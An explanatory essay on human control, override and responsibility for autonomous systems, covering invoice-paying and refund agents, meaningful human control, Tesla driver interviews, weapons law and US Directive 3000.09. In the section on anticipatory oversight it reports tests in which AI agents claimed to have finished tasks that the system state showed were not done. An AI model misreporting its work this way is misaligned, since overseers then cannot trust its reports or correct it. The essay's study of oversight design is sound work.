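# Human Control and Manual Override of Autonomous Systems: Who Answers When Machines Decide

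## Control, override and responsibility: the basic ideas

Human control of autonomous systems means keeping people in charge of machines that act without waiting for approval. It raises engineering questions about how to correct or halt such a machine, and legal and moral questions about who answers for the harm it does. These questions are much the same for weapons, cars, share-trading programs and software agents, and an invented case from an accounts office can introduce them.

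A wholesaler uses a software agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices, matches them against purchase orders and sends the money. At two in the morning, an invoice for £48,000 arrives under the name of a regular supplier, with new bank details. It carries a genuine order number, which a fraudster copied from a stolen email, and the agent pays it. When the accounts clerk opens the payment log at nine, the money has already left the receiving account.

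The fraudster is to blame but has vanished. That leaves the clerk, whose job description includes "monitoring" the agent; the finance manager, who let the agent make any payment under £50,000 on its own; the developer (the firm that built the agent); and the deployer (the wholesaler that put it to use). Each can make a plausible case that another is responsible.

### Where the person stands

An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one, whether or not it uses artificial intelligence (AI). Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, reserve "autonomy" for AI-driven systems and call machinery that follows fixed rules "automation". This distinction is useful to engineers because fixed rules give predictable results, but it matters less for questions of control. A twenty-line script that paid every invoice with a valid order number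 would also have sent the £48,000. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU institutions' use of personal data, likewise covers automated decisions with or without AI in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

People who work on these systems usually describe the human's position by reference to a "loop", meaning the decision-making process that the machine runs through. The US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the term in a 1965 review for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. A third position came later. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a Harvard law clinic, defined all three for weapons, and the definitions carry over to other machines:

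- *In the loop*: a person approves each action. The clerk releases every payment.
- *On the loop*: a person watches and can intervene. The agent pays by itself while the clerk follows the queue and can pull a payment out.
- *Out of the loop*: no person does either during operation.

The wholesaler's clerk was officially on the loop, but at two in the morning she was effectively out of the loop. Human Rights Watch allowed for such cases by counting a weapon as fully autonomous if a human is on the loop but supervision is very limited.

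DiNapoli wants the US Department of Defense to stop using the idea of a loop, partly because a person's position depends on which process the loop is taken to cover. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a car at a set distance from the car in front. If the process is driving the car, the driver who steers and sets the speed is in the loop. If it is only managing speed and distance, the same driver is on the loop, watching. The wholesaler's finance manager approved the supplier in March, so the wholesaler could likewise claim that a human was "in the loop" for the fraudulent payment by defining the loop to include both choosing suppliers and paying them.

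Defining the loop narrowly, around the single action that can do the harm, removes most of this problem. It does not address DiNapoli's other complaint, that being in the loop requires no minimum quality of human involvement. A clerk who clicks "release" four hundred times a morning without reading anything is in the loop by any definition.

### Approving, overriding and stopping

A person can also hold different powers over the machine, and people often treat them as the same. In 2012, Human Rights Watch described the person on the loop as someone who can "override" the robot's actions. In a follow-up briefing, Human Rights Watch (2013) gave the same person the power to "intervene and terminate engagements". A control plan needs to specify which of these powers the supervisor (the person assigned to watch the system and intervene) has.

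Approval comes before the action. If the clerk does nothing, no money moves. The price is delay on every invoice, honest ones included.

A manual override lets a person replace the machine's action with their own while the system keeps running. The clerk cancels the £48,000 transfer, rings the supplier and pays the old account, and the agent carries on with the rest of the queue. If the clerk does nothing, the payment goes through. The override therefore works only if the clerk notices in time, and with a bank transfer they may have only seconds.

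A stop mechanism, popularly called a kill switch, halts all or part of a system. For example, if someone withdraws a payment agent's access to the bank, all its payments stop, including the legitimate ones. Whether stopping is harmless depends on what the system was doing. A payment agent can usually be stopped overnight without harm, but not on the night before wages are due, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger. Engineers therefore plan for a safe state, a condition in which the halted system does no further harm.

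Operators may have an override control but lack the authority to use it. The EDPS lists the belief that human operators can always overrule the machine in practice as a false assumption about oversight. Some hold back because they fear the consequences if the machine later turns out to have been right. The EDPS has since published a checklist for organisations. According to the law firm DLA Piper, it covers whether operators have the authority to override, suspend or disregard the system's output. These powers are close to the three described above, since disregarding a recommendation means withholding approval.

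### Five things "responsible" can mean

When the wholesaler's directors ask who is responsible, they may be asking any of five questions.

| Sense | Question to ask | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | Who or what contributed to it? | The fraudster, the agent, the manager who set the limit, the developer |
| Having a duty to prevent it | Whose job was it? | The clerk, on paper; the manager, for the limit |
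| Deserving blame | Whom can others fairly condemn? | The fraudster; anyone else only if they had enough control and knowledge |
| Owing an explanation | Who must account for it, and to whom? | The wholesaler to its owners; the developer to the wholesaler |
| Owing compensation | Who must pay? | Whoever the contracts, the insurance and the law pick out |

Most lists of this kind descend from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt Hart's scheme to AI and set a low bar for causing: an actor need only be *a* cause of the harm, not the main one. A machine can clear that bar. In their view it can also have tasks, but it cannot have duties or deserve blame, because it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. So "the agent did it" may be perfectly true in the first sense and still leave the other four questions open.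 (Other lists divide the ground differently. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, as *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) sets it out, also has five senses, but one of them is trustworthiness, which is a judgement of a person or organisation more than of one event.)

People most often confuse two senses of responsibility, blame and explanation. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, the legal philosopher Duff (2009) separates them using the example of a damaged car. Someone comes home to find their car dented, and a neighbour admits to having driven into it. The owner should not blame the neighbour yet, since the steering may have failed without warning, or a child may have run into the road. But the owner can expect an account of what happened, and may fairly criticise a neighbour who shrugs and walks off. Duff argues that people owe such an account even for accidents that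 were nobody's fault. The wholesaler would therefore still owe its owners an explanation even if it showed that nobody did anything wrong.

Public officials have a duty to explain themselves before a public forum, in addition to the everyday duty to give other people their reasons. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish these duties in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* and note that AI can make both harder to fulfil. For example, a doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system may have no reasons to give the patient.

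Victims can also sometimes be compensated while the question of blame stays open. Porter and colleagues treat causing the harm as a precondition of legal liability, but *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, describes an exception called vicarious responsibility, in which a party is answerable for someone else's conduct without having contributed to the harm. Employers are the familiar example.

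### Control and knowledge

Philosophers since Aristotle have looked for two conditions before blaming someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes the usual view, on which the person must have had enough control over the action and been aware of what they were doing, and meeting both conditions is enough. Duff gives the example of a guest who knocks over a host's Ming vase. The guest is not to blame if a running child shoved him into it, because he lacked control, or if someone had just put the vase behind the door he was opening, because he could not have known it was there.

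Autonomy weakens control partly because machines can act before people can react. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, gives the examples of high-frequency trading and missile defence, where no human makes the final decision. Delegation also weakens control, even when there is plenty of time. The finance manager's last decision was about a £50,000 limit, not this invoice. Control is weaker still when many people contribute to a system. Coeckelbergh describes software with a long history, in which different people wrote the code, gathered the data and maintained the parts, so each of them controlled only part of the result (the "problem of many hands").

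People also know less about what a machine-learning system will do. It can reach its goal without explicit instructions for getting there, which, as Porter and colleagues observe, makes its behaviour more uncertain than that of ordinary software. The payment agent's developer had never heard of this supplier, and the clerk does not know how much weight the agent gives to a change of bank details. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci conclude that people around such systems will more often have a legitimate excuse for acting wrongly, because nobody could reasonably have predicted or prevented the outcome. Matthias (2004) named the resulting problem in *The responsibility gap*.

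Most philosophers hold that ignorance does not fully excuse a person who is to blame for being ignorant. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button at a fitness centre, thinking it is a light switch, and starts a treadmill with Mary standing on it. She falls and breaks an arm. If John had received a booklet explaining the button but thrown it away unread, his mistake may not excuse him. A manager who switches on a payment agent without finding out what it checks is in much the same position.

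Philosophers disagree about how much a person must foresee to be blamed for a harm. Some say John is to blame for the broken arm only if he believed this kind of injury might follow, while others say it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt. On the strict view, the finance manager would have had to imagine a forged invoice with a copied order number. On the looser view, she needed only to know that criminals send false invoices, which every finance manager knows. The strict view would excuse nearly everyone who deploys a complicated machine, which counts against it as a working rule.

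Losing control does not fully excuse a person either. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, describes a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He had no control during the seizure, but he did when he got into the car, and he knew the risk. The chapter applies the same reasoning to people who choose to use autonomous systems, while conceding that a responsibility gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm. This reasoning supports blaming the finance manager, who weighed the convenience and took the risk, but it gives little reason to blame the clerk, who did not choose the agent and could not watch it while she slept. With autonomous systems, the people who had the control and knowledge that justify blame are often those who designed and approved the arrangement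 months before the harm.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

In March 2013 a British minister assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had judged that it would be legal for an unmanned aircraft to fire based on its own sensors, without reference to any human authority, if the system properly applied the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The campaign group Article 36 compared the two statements in *Killer Robots* (2013). It argued that someone always sets some parameters of a mission, so a promise of "human control" without further detail rules out very little.

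Article 36 therefore asked for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks. Planners would need adequate information about the target area and the weapon's effects, a human operator would have to start the attack by a positive action, and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the outcome. Two years later, Article 36 (2015) said more bluntly that control must mean more than pressing a button when prompted by a computer.

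Article 36 took the idea to the United Nations talks on conventional weapons. In its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), the group asked at what point human control over a weapon stops being meaningful. By May 2014 many states were welcoming the concept as a basis for discussion, according to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. UNIDIR thought "meaningful human control" had an advantage over talk of humans in or out of the loop, because it drew attention to the quality of the control. It also noticed that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks", so that some meant control over a weapon system and others meant control over each use of it.

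That loss of precision probably helped the phrase spread, since without the attacks it fits any machine. Liu and Xu follow its use into driving, medical diagnosis and the courts, where people have the same two worries, that nobody can correct harm in time and that nobody can trace decisions to a person. In public decision-making, the worry is often that the human is there for show. A post on the constitutional-law site Verfassungsblog (2025) asks whether a person's mere presence in an automated decision implies accountability or is largely symbolic. The EDPS reserves "meaningful" for oversight that improves the decisions and is not a formality. AI agents such as the wholesaler's belong on the list because, as Porter and colleagues note, language models with access to tools can now pursue complex goals independently over long periods, and a supervisor cannot look at every step.

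No definition of "meaningful human control" is generally accepted, and UNIDIR acknowledged early on that "meaningful" is subjective. A workable definition is control strong enough that people steer what the system does and others can fairly hold them responsible for it. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made this more precise with two conditions, "tracking" and "tracing".

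### The order of the work

The wholesaler has to do most of the work before the agent makes its first payment. It needs a test of whether a proposed arrangement amounts to meaningful control, and then has to choose which payments need human involvement. In its checklist for organisations, EDPS (2026) advises matching the oversight to the risk, which here might mean requiring approval for any change of bank details and lighter checks for the monthly electricity bill. The supervisor needs enough information and time to notice problems. The company then needs a way to override a single bad payment, a way to stop an agent that is going wrong altogether, and a decision about who may order a shutdown at night without calling a director first.

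The wholesaler and the developer would also do well to divide the duties and costs in advance, before either has a position to defend. If money still disappears, investigators have to trace the loss to the people responsible, in each of the five senses of responsibility. Novels and films about machines that nobody can switch off can suggest useful, awkward questions about the plan, as long as nobody treats them as forecasts. The evidence for all these measures is uneven, and a company with a limited budget needs to know which of them have worked.

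## Testing whether human control is meaningful

The wholesaler in the invoice case could tell its auditors that a clerk monitors the payment agent. Deciding whether this counts as control requires a test that the arrangement could fail. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts a test from the philosophy of free will, and much of the later work starts from it.

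### From guidance control to tracking and tracing

In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it, which places two requirements on the process that led to the action. First, the process must respond to reasons, so that a strong reason to act differently would usually have led to a different action. An agoraphobic who agrees that they ought to help someone in trouble in the street but cannot leave the house does not meet this requirement. Second, the process must be the person's own, meaning that they accept that it affects the world and that others may fairly react to them because of it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision, but someone acting under brainwashing can fairly say that the decision was not theirs.

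Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of the decision-making process. When a commander uses an autonomous weapon, people, software and procedures produce the decision together, so both requirements apply to the whole system. The requirement to respond to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and the requirement of ownership becomes the tracing condition.

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan leaves the room during a Wimbledon final, returns to a repeat of last year's match without realizing it, and concludes that Federer has won. Federer does go on to win, but the fan does not know it, because they would have believed the same thing if he had lost. Nozick therefore held that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. A weapon system that tracks the facts in this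 sense would report children at the target if they were there and would not report them if they were not.

A system under meaningful human control has to track, or respond to, the right facts and the right human reasons, so that it would act differently if the people in charge had good grounds to want something else. A good record is not enough to show this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. No system tracks perfectly, so someone has to decide how reliable it must be for its purpose.

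Tracing takes its name from the way people trace a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash back to the decision to drink. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may fairly hold them to account for those effects. The condition fails if nobody has both kinds of understanding, which can easily happen. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because nobody trained them properly.

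### Why a button is not enough

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a description of an operator "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". Like the clerk who releases payments unread, this operator is in the loop but has no information that could give them a reason to refuse. They would push the button even if the target were a school, so they contribute nothing to tracking. If they also do not know what the system can do, they cannot be the person that tracing requires.

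A traffic planner who never sees the cars in operation may contribute more to meaningful human control. Suppose an automated car cannot deal safely with cyclists, and the planner gives such cars a separate lane. The car's behavior now fits an important human reason, the safety of cyclists, because the car never encounters the situation it would handle badly. If the planner also understands the car's limits and accepts accountability for the scheme, they meet the tracing condition too.

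Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account falls between two other positions on autonomous weapons. The robotics critic Peter Asaro wants a human decision close in time to every attack, which they think is unnecessary in principle. Roorda thinks that following NATO's existing targeting procedures would be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that a rule requiring commanders to understand a weapon does not make them able to understand it. A commander would have to judge, among other things, the weapon's range and accuracy, its compliance with the laws of war in that particular place, its resistance to tampering and the training of its operators.

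The phrase about the button comes from an earlier military account, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, 2015). It requires that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, that they have enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and that the weapon is tested and its operators trained. This account is easier to check than the 2018 account because it concerns identifiable operators and the law supplies the relevant reasons. It fits less well where no operator decides on each action. The 2018 account covers those cases, but its users must work out whose reasons count.

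Neither version guarantees good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both of their conditions, and is therefore in control and culpable.

### Four questions for engineers

An engineer cannot follow the instruction "track the relevant reasons." In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) tried to make it usable by proposing four properties that a system should have. The group, which included engineers, designers and philosophers, developed the properties through structured discussion and illustrated them with automated cars and hiring software, but did not test them experimentally. Each property can be phrased as a question and paired with a check.

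- *Is there a written list of the situations in which the system may act, and does something enforce it?* Carmakers already specify the roads and weather their systems can handle. The group adds moral limits, since a system may be able to do things it ought not to do, just as a hammer can injure someone. To check, present the system with a situation outside the list and see whether it acts.
- *Do the people and the machine have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits?* A car is in danger if the driver thinks the software is steering while the software treats the driver as in charge. To check, ask the supervisor to predict what the system will do in twenty cases, then run them.
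- *Does anyone have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability?* The rule is that ability must be at least as great as authority, and authority at least as great as responsibility. A driver may have every right to take over but be unable to if the alarm sounds at the last second. To check, run a timed drill.
- *Can an investigator get from any outcome to the human decisions behind it, and did those people know what they were deciding?* To check, pick ten outcomes at random, follow the records back and interview the people named in them.

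Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think that a system must have each of these four properties to at least some degree to be under meaningful human control, but that having all four does not guarantee it. They do not specify how much of each property is enough.

### What Tesla drivers reported

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, applied the two conditions to Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, systems in daily use that steer, brake and accelerate while the driver supervises. They analysed 99 existing interviews with users, after excluding four in German. The interviewers had not mentioned meaningful human control.

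For tracking, the team searched the transcripts for remarks about four safety features. To see whether a feature met the manufacturer's expectations, it checked whether the feature had behaved as Tesla's website describes. To see whether it met the driver's expectations, the team checked whether the driver had felt safe or trusted the feature. For tracing, the team looked only at drivers, because Tesla's terms make them responsible. It checked whether they stayed alert with their hands on the wheel, stayed ready to correct the car and accepted responsibility for it.

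Lane-keeping and blind-spot monitoring met both sets of expectations in more than 80% of the remarks about them. Emergency braking and collision warnings had a mixed record. One driver said the braking had prevented a crash with a car that stopped suddenly. Another said the car would have driven over a piece of wood at motorway speed, and others complained of braking for no reason. Some features did what Tesla says they do and still alarmed people, as when a car kept to its lane but passed too close to parked vehicles. Tracing varied with how consistently drivers followed the safety instructions, how confident they were and which of the two systems they were using.

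These results depend heavily on what the team chose to measure. An earlier analysis of the same interviews, *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024), shows that feeling safe is weak evidence of tracking. It compared the car's manoeuvres with what the driver had wanted. On 13 of the 54 occasions when drivers described feeling safe, the manoeuvre did not match their wishes. One driver felt safe because he kept a foot on the accelerator, ready to override sudden braking, so he was relying more on his own reactions than on the car.

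The tracing questions mostly measure whether drivers follow instructions. A driver can keep both hands on the wheel without knowing that bright sunlight may blind a camera. The study also looked only at drivers, so it could not show whether an engineer at Tesla meets the tracing condition.

Another weakness is the sample, which came largely from Tesla fan groups on social media and included Beta users whom Tesla had picked partly by their safety scores. The interviewees were also describing their own behaviour. Gershon, Haus and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, observed 14 newcomers to Autopilot for a month and found that they learned when they could get away with doing other things. The interview study is more useful as a model for questioning users than for judging Tesla.

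### Whose reasons, and what if they run out?

The tracking condition refers to "relevant" reasons without saying whose they are. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp (2022) proposed that systems should follow only normative reasons, the considerations that actually count for or against an action, and ignore those that merely motivate the user. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, applies this proposal to an automated car. The car could rightly refuse to flatten a neighbour's flower bed for a user who wants revenge. But it might also refuse to take a gambling addict to a casino to lose a child's college fund, and few people want a car that vets their destinations. A written list of the kind Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend can address this by stating that the car must not judge the user's choice of destination.

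Veluwenkamp also saw a harder problem, which is that some good reasons, such as the reason not to injure bystanders, may apply to everyone. A system that follows them is not following any particular person's reasons, so tracking cannot show who is responsible. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that reasons apply to people through their roles. A duty of confidentiality may rest on a universal principle, but it binds a particular manager as a member of a particular institution. They concede that their answer works only where someone holds such a role. An organisation should therefore name the role before it switches on the system.

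Kozlovski's own objection is that reasons often don't determine a single right action. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better and that they are not exactly equal. An officer deciding how to respond to a mutiny can face the same problem. Software could put a number on every consideration and calculate a "best" response, but the numbers would be invented. The problem also weakens tracing. If a system recommends patient A over patient B for an organ, and the reasons allow either choice, the doctor cannot justify the recommendation just by pointing to A's age.

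Kozlovski considers several responses. The system could decline to make recommendations in such cases, which would make it much less useful if they are common. Designers could build in a method of choosing and explain the trade-offs to the user. Or a person could commit to one option, which on the philosopher Ruth Chang's view creates a new reason for it. Kozlovski leaves the choice between these responses to future research, but an organisation can already require the system to stay within the acceptable options and have a named person decide openly how to choose among them. This makes the decision traceable, unlike an arbitrary weighting hidden in the software.

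The most practical complaint about "meaningful human control" is that the term is too vague to enforce. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, cites Ekelhof's view that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the conditions people work in. Horowitz and Scharre also criticised the term's continued use without an agreed meaning. Others have tried to make it concrete. Amoroso and Tamburrini, for example, propose "if-then" rules that specify the human control required for a given mission, location and type of weapon.

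The complaint of vagueness is fair when a law, contract or treaty demands "meaningful human control" without saying more. It applies less to the individual questions, because an inspector can establish whether a log names the person who set a limit, or whether a supervisor's refusal prevents a payment. It is still unclear how many good answers are enough, and a regulator or customer would have to set that standard for each use.

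### Oversight before the agent acts

AI agents are difficult to supervise because they take many small actions that may together have a serious effect. Baum and colleagues give the example of a research leader whose software agent handles her mail and declines meetings. Each refusal is sensible because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. Over a week, though, most refusals go to students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She would object to this pattern if she saw it, but she could not detect it from any single refusal. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of the agent, and checking totals periodically is too coarse to protect what she cares about.

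The paper therefore proposes anticipatory oversight, in which more of the supervision happens in advance. Before the agent starts, the person responsible writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the purposes of the work, the limits of the agent's authority, the considerations to weigh when the rules don't give an answer, and the conditions for handing a case back to a person. The agent then works alone until one of those conditions applies. Afterwards the person inspects whole sequences of actions, looks for patterns such as the neglected students, and revises the agenda. This applies tracking to her general commitments as well as to individual messages.

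Baum and colleagues also argue that whoever sets the agenda must explain and justify any harm that follows, even if they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. They conclude that the organisation should postpone using a high-risk agent if it cannot be made to follow an agenda or if its records are too large for a person to inspect.

The proposal is a philosophical argument, and some of the evidence it cites gives reason for caution. In live tests by Shapira and colleagues, agents reported completing tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. Inspectors should therefore rely on the system's own records rather than the agent's summary. Kilov and colleagues found that language models handle tidy ethical test cases well but struggle to pick out what matters morally in messy material, which weakens the part of the proposal that relies on the agent's judgement.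 Limits enforced by separate software deserve more trust than that judgement.

### A refund agent, scored and redesigned

Suppose an online shop that sells kitchen appliances uses a language model as its customer-service agent. The model can refund up to £150 per claim without approval, a limit the head of customer service set after a sales demonstration. Company policy is to refund lost or faulty items. A team leader is assigned to oversee the agent and does so by reading a daily total.

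To test tracking, the shop replays 100 old claims for missing parcels on a copy of the agent, changing one thing at a time. Changing the courier's record from "lost" to "delivered and signed for" alters 11 decisions. Rewriting a calm message as an angry one alters 46. The agent responds mainly to anger, much as the image classifier responded to snow.

| Question | What the shop finds | Score |
|---|---|---|
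| Do refunds follow the facts? | Tone matters more than the courier's record | Fail |
| Do refunds follow the shop's reasons? | A new returns deadline takes effect at once, but the agent does not treat like cases alike | Partial |
| Does one person understand the agent and accept answering for it? | The developer's engineers know about the tone problem; the head of customer service accepts responsibility but does not know about it | Fail |
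| Is there an enforced list of what the agent may do? | The payment software enforces £150 per claim, but customers can make any number of claims | Partial |
| Do people and machine have compatible pictures? | The team leader correctly predicts 9 decisions out of 20 | Fail |
| Does responsibility stay within authority, and authority within ability? | The team leader answers for bad refunds and may block them, but sees them only after the money has gone | Fail |
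| Can an investigator trace a refund to human decisions? | The log has the conversation and the amount, but not the policy version or who set the limit | Partial |

The agent is not under meaningful human control. The £150 limit caps the loss on each claim, but nobody can direct which claims it pays.

The shop begins the redesign by separating the payment decision from the conversation. The agent still talks to customers and collects evidence, but for missing parcels a separate program checks the courier's record and the customer's past claims before it releases any money. The program also caps refunds at £150 per customer over three months, so nobody can split a large claim into small ones. If the records conflict, the case goes to the team leader.

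The team leader's decision now has to take effect. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that a system may still be able to proceed after a reviewer records a rejection. The shop therefore sets up the payment program to hold the money until the team leader approves. Jarmak also advises expanding an agent's authority one type of action at a time, without treating success with one type as evidence that the agent can handle another. The shop lets the agent handle missing parcels alone but still requires approval for faulty goods.

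The head of customer service goes through the known faults with the developer's engineers, runs the replay test herself and signs the results, so one person now both understands the system and is responsible for it. She also decides what to do when there is no clear reason to decide either way, as with a toaster that fails a week after its guarantee expires. In that case she chooses a £20 voucher and writes down why. The log now records the evidence, the rule applied and the name of the person who approved that rule. Every week she compares outcomes for different groups of customers, including those who write angrily and those who write in poor English.

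When the shop repeats the replay test, decisions about missing parcels depend on the courier's record and no longer on the customer's anger. The team leader, who can now see the evidence and the rule for each case, correctly predicts 19 out of 20 decisions. The shop can reasonably claim meaningful human control over these refunds, but not yet over refunds for faulty goods, where the agent interprets customers' photographs and the team leader approves its recommendations. The claim for faulty goods depends on whether the team leader looks at the photographs.

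## Choosing which decisions need a person

A team leader who reviews forty refund claims a day can study the photograph of every faulty toaster, but with four thousand claims the same person would click through them without looking closely. Organisations therefore have to choose in advance which decisions get a person's attention.

Five criteria recur in existing rules and guidance: whether anyone can undo the action, how much harm a mistake would do, how much time there is, whether the decision needs moral or legal judgment, and how predictable the setting is.

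| Criterion | Paying a supplier with new bank details | Shooting at a missile approaching a warship | Shooting at a gunman in a town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo it? | Rarely, once the money moves | No | No |
| Serious mistake to fear | Losing £48,000 | Destroying a friendly aircraft or an airliner | Killing a civilian or a fighter who is surrendering |
| Time available | Days | Seconds | Seconds to hours |
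| Moral or legal judgment | Little | Little in empty sea, more near air routes | A great deal |
| Predictability | High | Fairly high | Low |

The wholesaler should clearly have a person check new bank details, since someone can ring the supplier and a day's wait harms nobody. The missile case is harder because severity and irreversibility both favour human approval, but the ship may sink while the person is deciding.

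Where money measures the harm, a rough calculation helps. Human approval is worth having if

p × c × H > D

where p is the chance that the machine's proposed action is wrong, c is the chance that the person would catch the error, H is the harm that catching it prevents, and D is the cost of involving the person, including the cost of waiting. Suppose one change of bank details in 200 is fraudulent, the average loss is £20,000 and a phone call exposes four frauds in five. Each check then saves £80 on average, far more than ten minutes of a clerk's time costs. If one electricity bill in 50,000 is wrong, with £400 at stake, the same check saves less than a penny.

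When seconds count, D rises because waiting does harm, and c falls because a hurried person misses more. Approval then loses its value even though H is unchanged. The formula also leaves out harms that nobody can price, and any right people may have to a human decision regardless of the error rate.

One solution is to have a person decide earlier. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. A captain cannot approve each burst but can decide when to switch on the automatic mode, and can keep it off near civil air routes. The gun then operates in a more predictable setting, as an automated car does when cyclists have a separate lane. Some risk remains. In 2003, for example, Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

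Designers can sometimes give a person time to review a decision by making the system's immediate action reversible. A bank can freeze a suspicious payment at once and let a person decide within the hour whether to cancel it.

Whether a decision needs a person also depends partly on whether anyone needs it made quickly. The wholesaler's agent paid a fraudster at two in the morning, although no supplier needed the money before morning. In war, speed is often necessary, but each side partly creates that need for the other. If one army's drones attack without waiting for a person's approval, the other army has too little time to seek approval for its defence.

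### What the law requires of an attacker

Weapons are the most developed case, partly because the laws of war already require attackers to make specific judgments. The main duties are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977). Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and they must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They may not attack anyone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the core of these rules as binding.

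Verifying a target can be close to measurement, and software may match a radar signal to a known air-defence system better than a tired soldier can. Weighing civilian harm against military advantage is less like measurement, because the two have no common unit. Destroying a bridge may justify a serious risk to civilians on the day of an enemy advance but almost no risk a week later.

The protocol places the duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which lawyers generally take to mean people. It sets no limit on how long before the strike they may make their judgment. Suppose a commander launches a drone that will circle for six hours over 400 square kilometres and dive on any air-defence radar it detects. The commander can judge that such radars are military targets, but can't judge whether a family will be sheltering beside one five hours later. If the drone searches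 for only twenty minutes, over an empty hillside that a scout has just observed, the judgment made at launch still holds when the drone strikes.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, proposed rules in May 2021 that would keep attacks closely tied to a commander's judgment. It asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. That prohibition would probably cover a weapon that keeps learning after its release. The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. A weapon that homes in on tanks could remain legal, even though it kills their crews, because it targets a military object.

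For the remaining weapons, the ICRC proposed restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, and limiting the duration, area and scale of their use. Armed forces could use them only where no civilians are present, and a person would have to be able to supervise the weapons, intervene in time and switch them off.

The ban on targeting people is the most open to dispute of these proposals. A sentry gun in an empty, fenced border zone might make fewer mistakes than a frightened conscript, so a comparison of error rates alone could favour the gun. The ICRC objects partly on legal grounds, because the gun would have to recognise surrender and injury, which depend on context. It also objects morally to a machine process deciding who dies, and a lower error rate does not answer that objection.

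### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires every weapon to be designed so that the people in charge can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 version used the same words, which CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, describes as a centrepiece of the US position at the United Nations.

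The directive does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised this ambiguity when the Pentagon revised the text. At the UN talks in 2018, the United States had defended the word as deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgment varies between weapons and missions. That is a fair reason for a policy that covers both torpedoes and drone swarms, but the flexibility also means that an outsider can hardly ever show that a weapon breaks the rule.

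The procedural requirements are easier to check. A new autonomous weapon generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A substantial change to its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment triggers another review. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get more input from the operator. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

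The directive addresses the warship's problem by exempting some defensive weapons from the senior review. The exemption covers weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided an operator supervises them and they select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. The Pentagon accepts less human involvement where time is short, but only for defence and only against objects. A similar exemption covers weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, though the case for haste is weaker there because there is no crew to protect.

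The directive excludes cyber capabilities and mines. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that the directive also binds only the Defense Department, so it does not cover the CIA, the police or border control.

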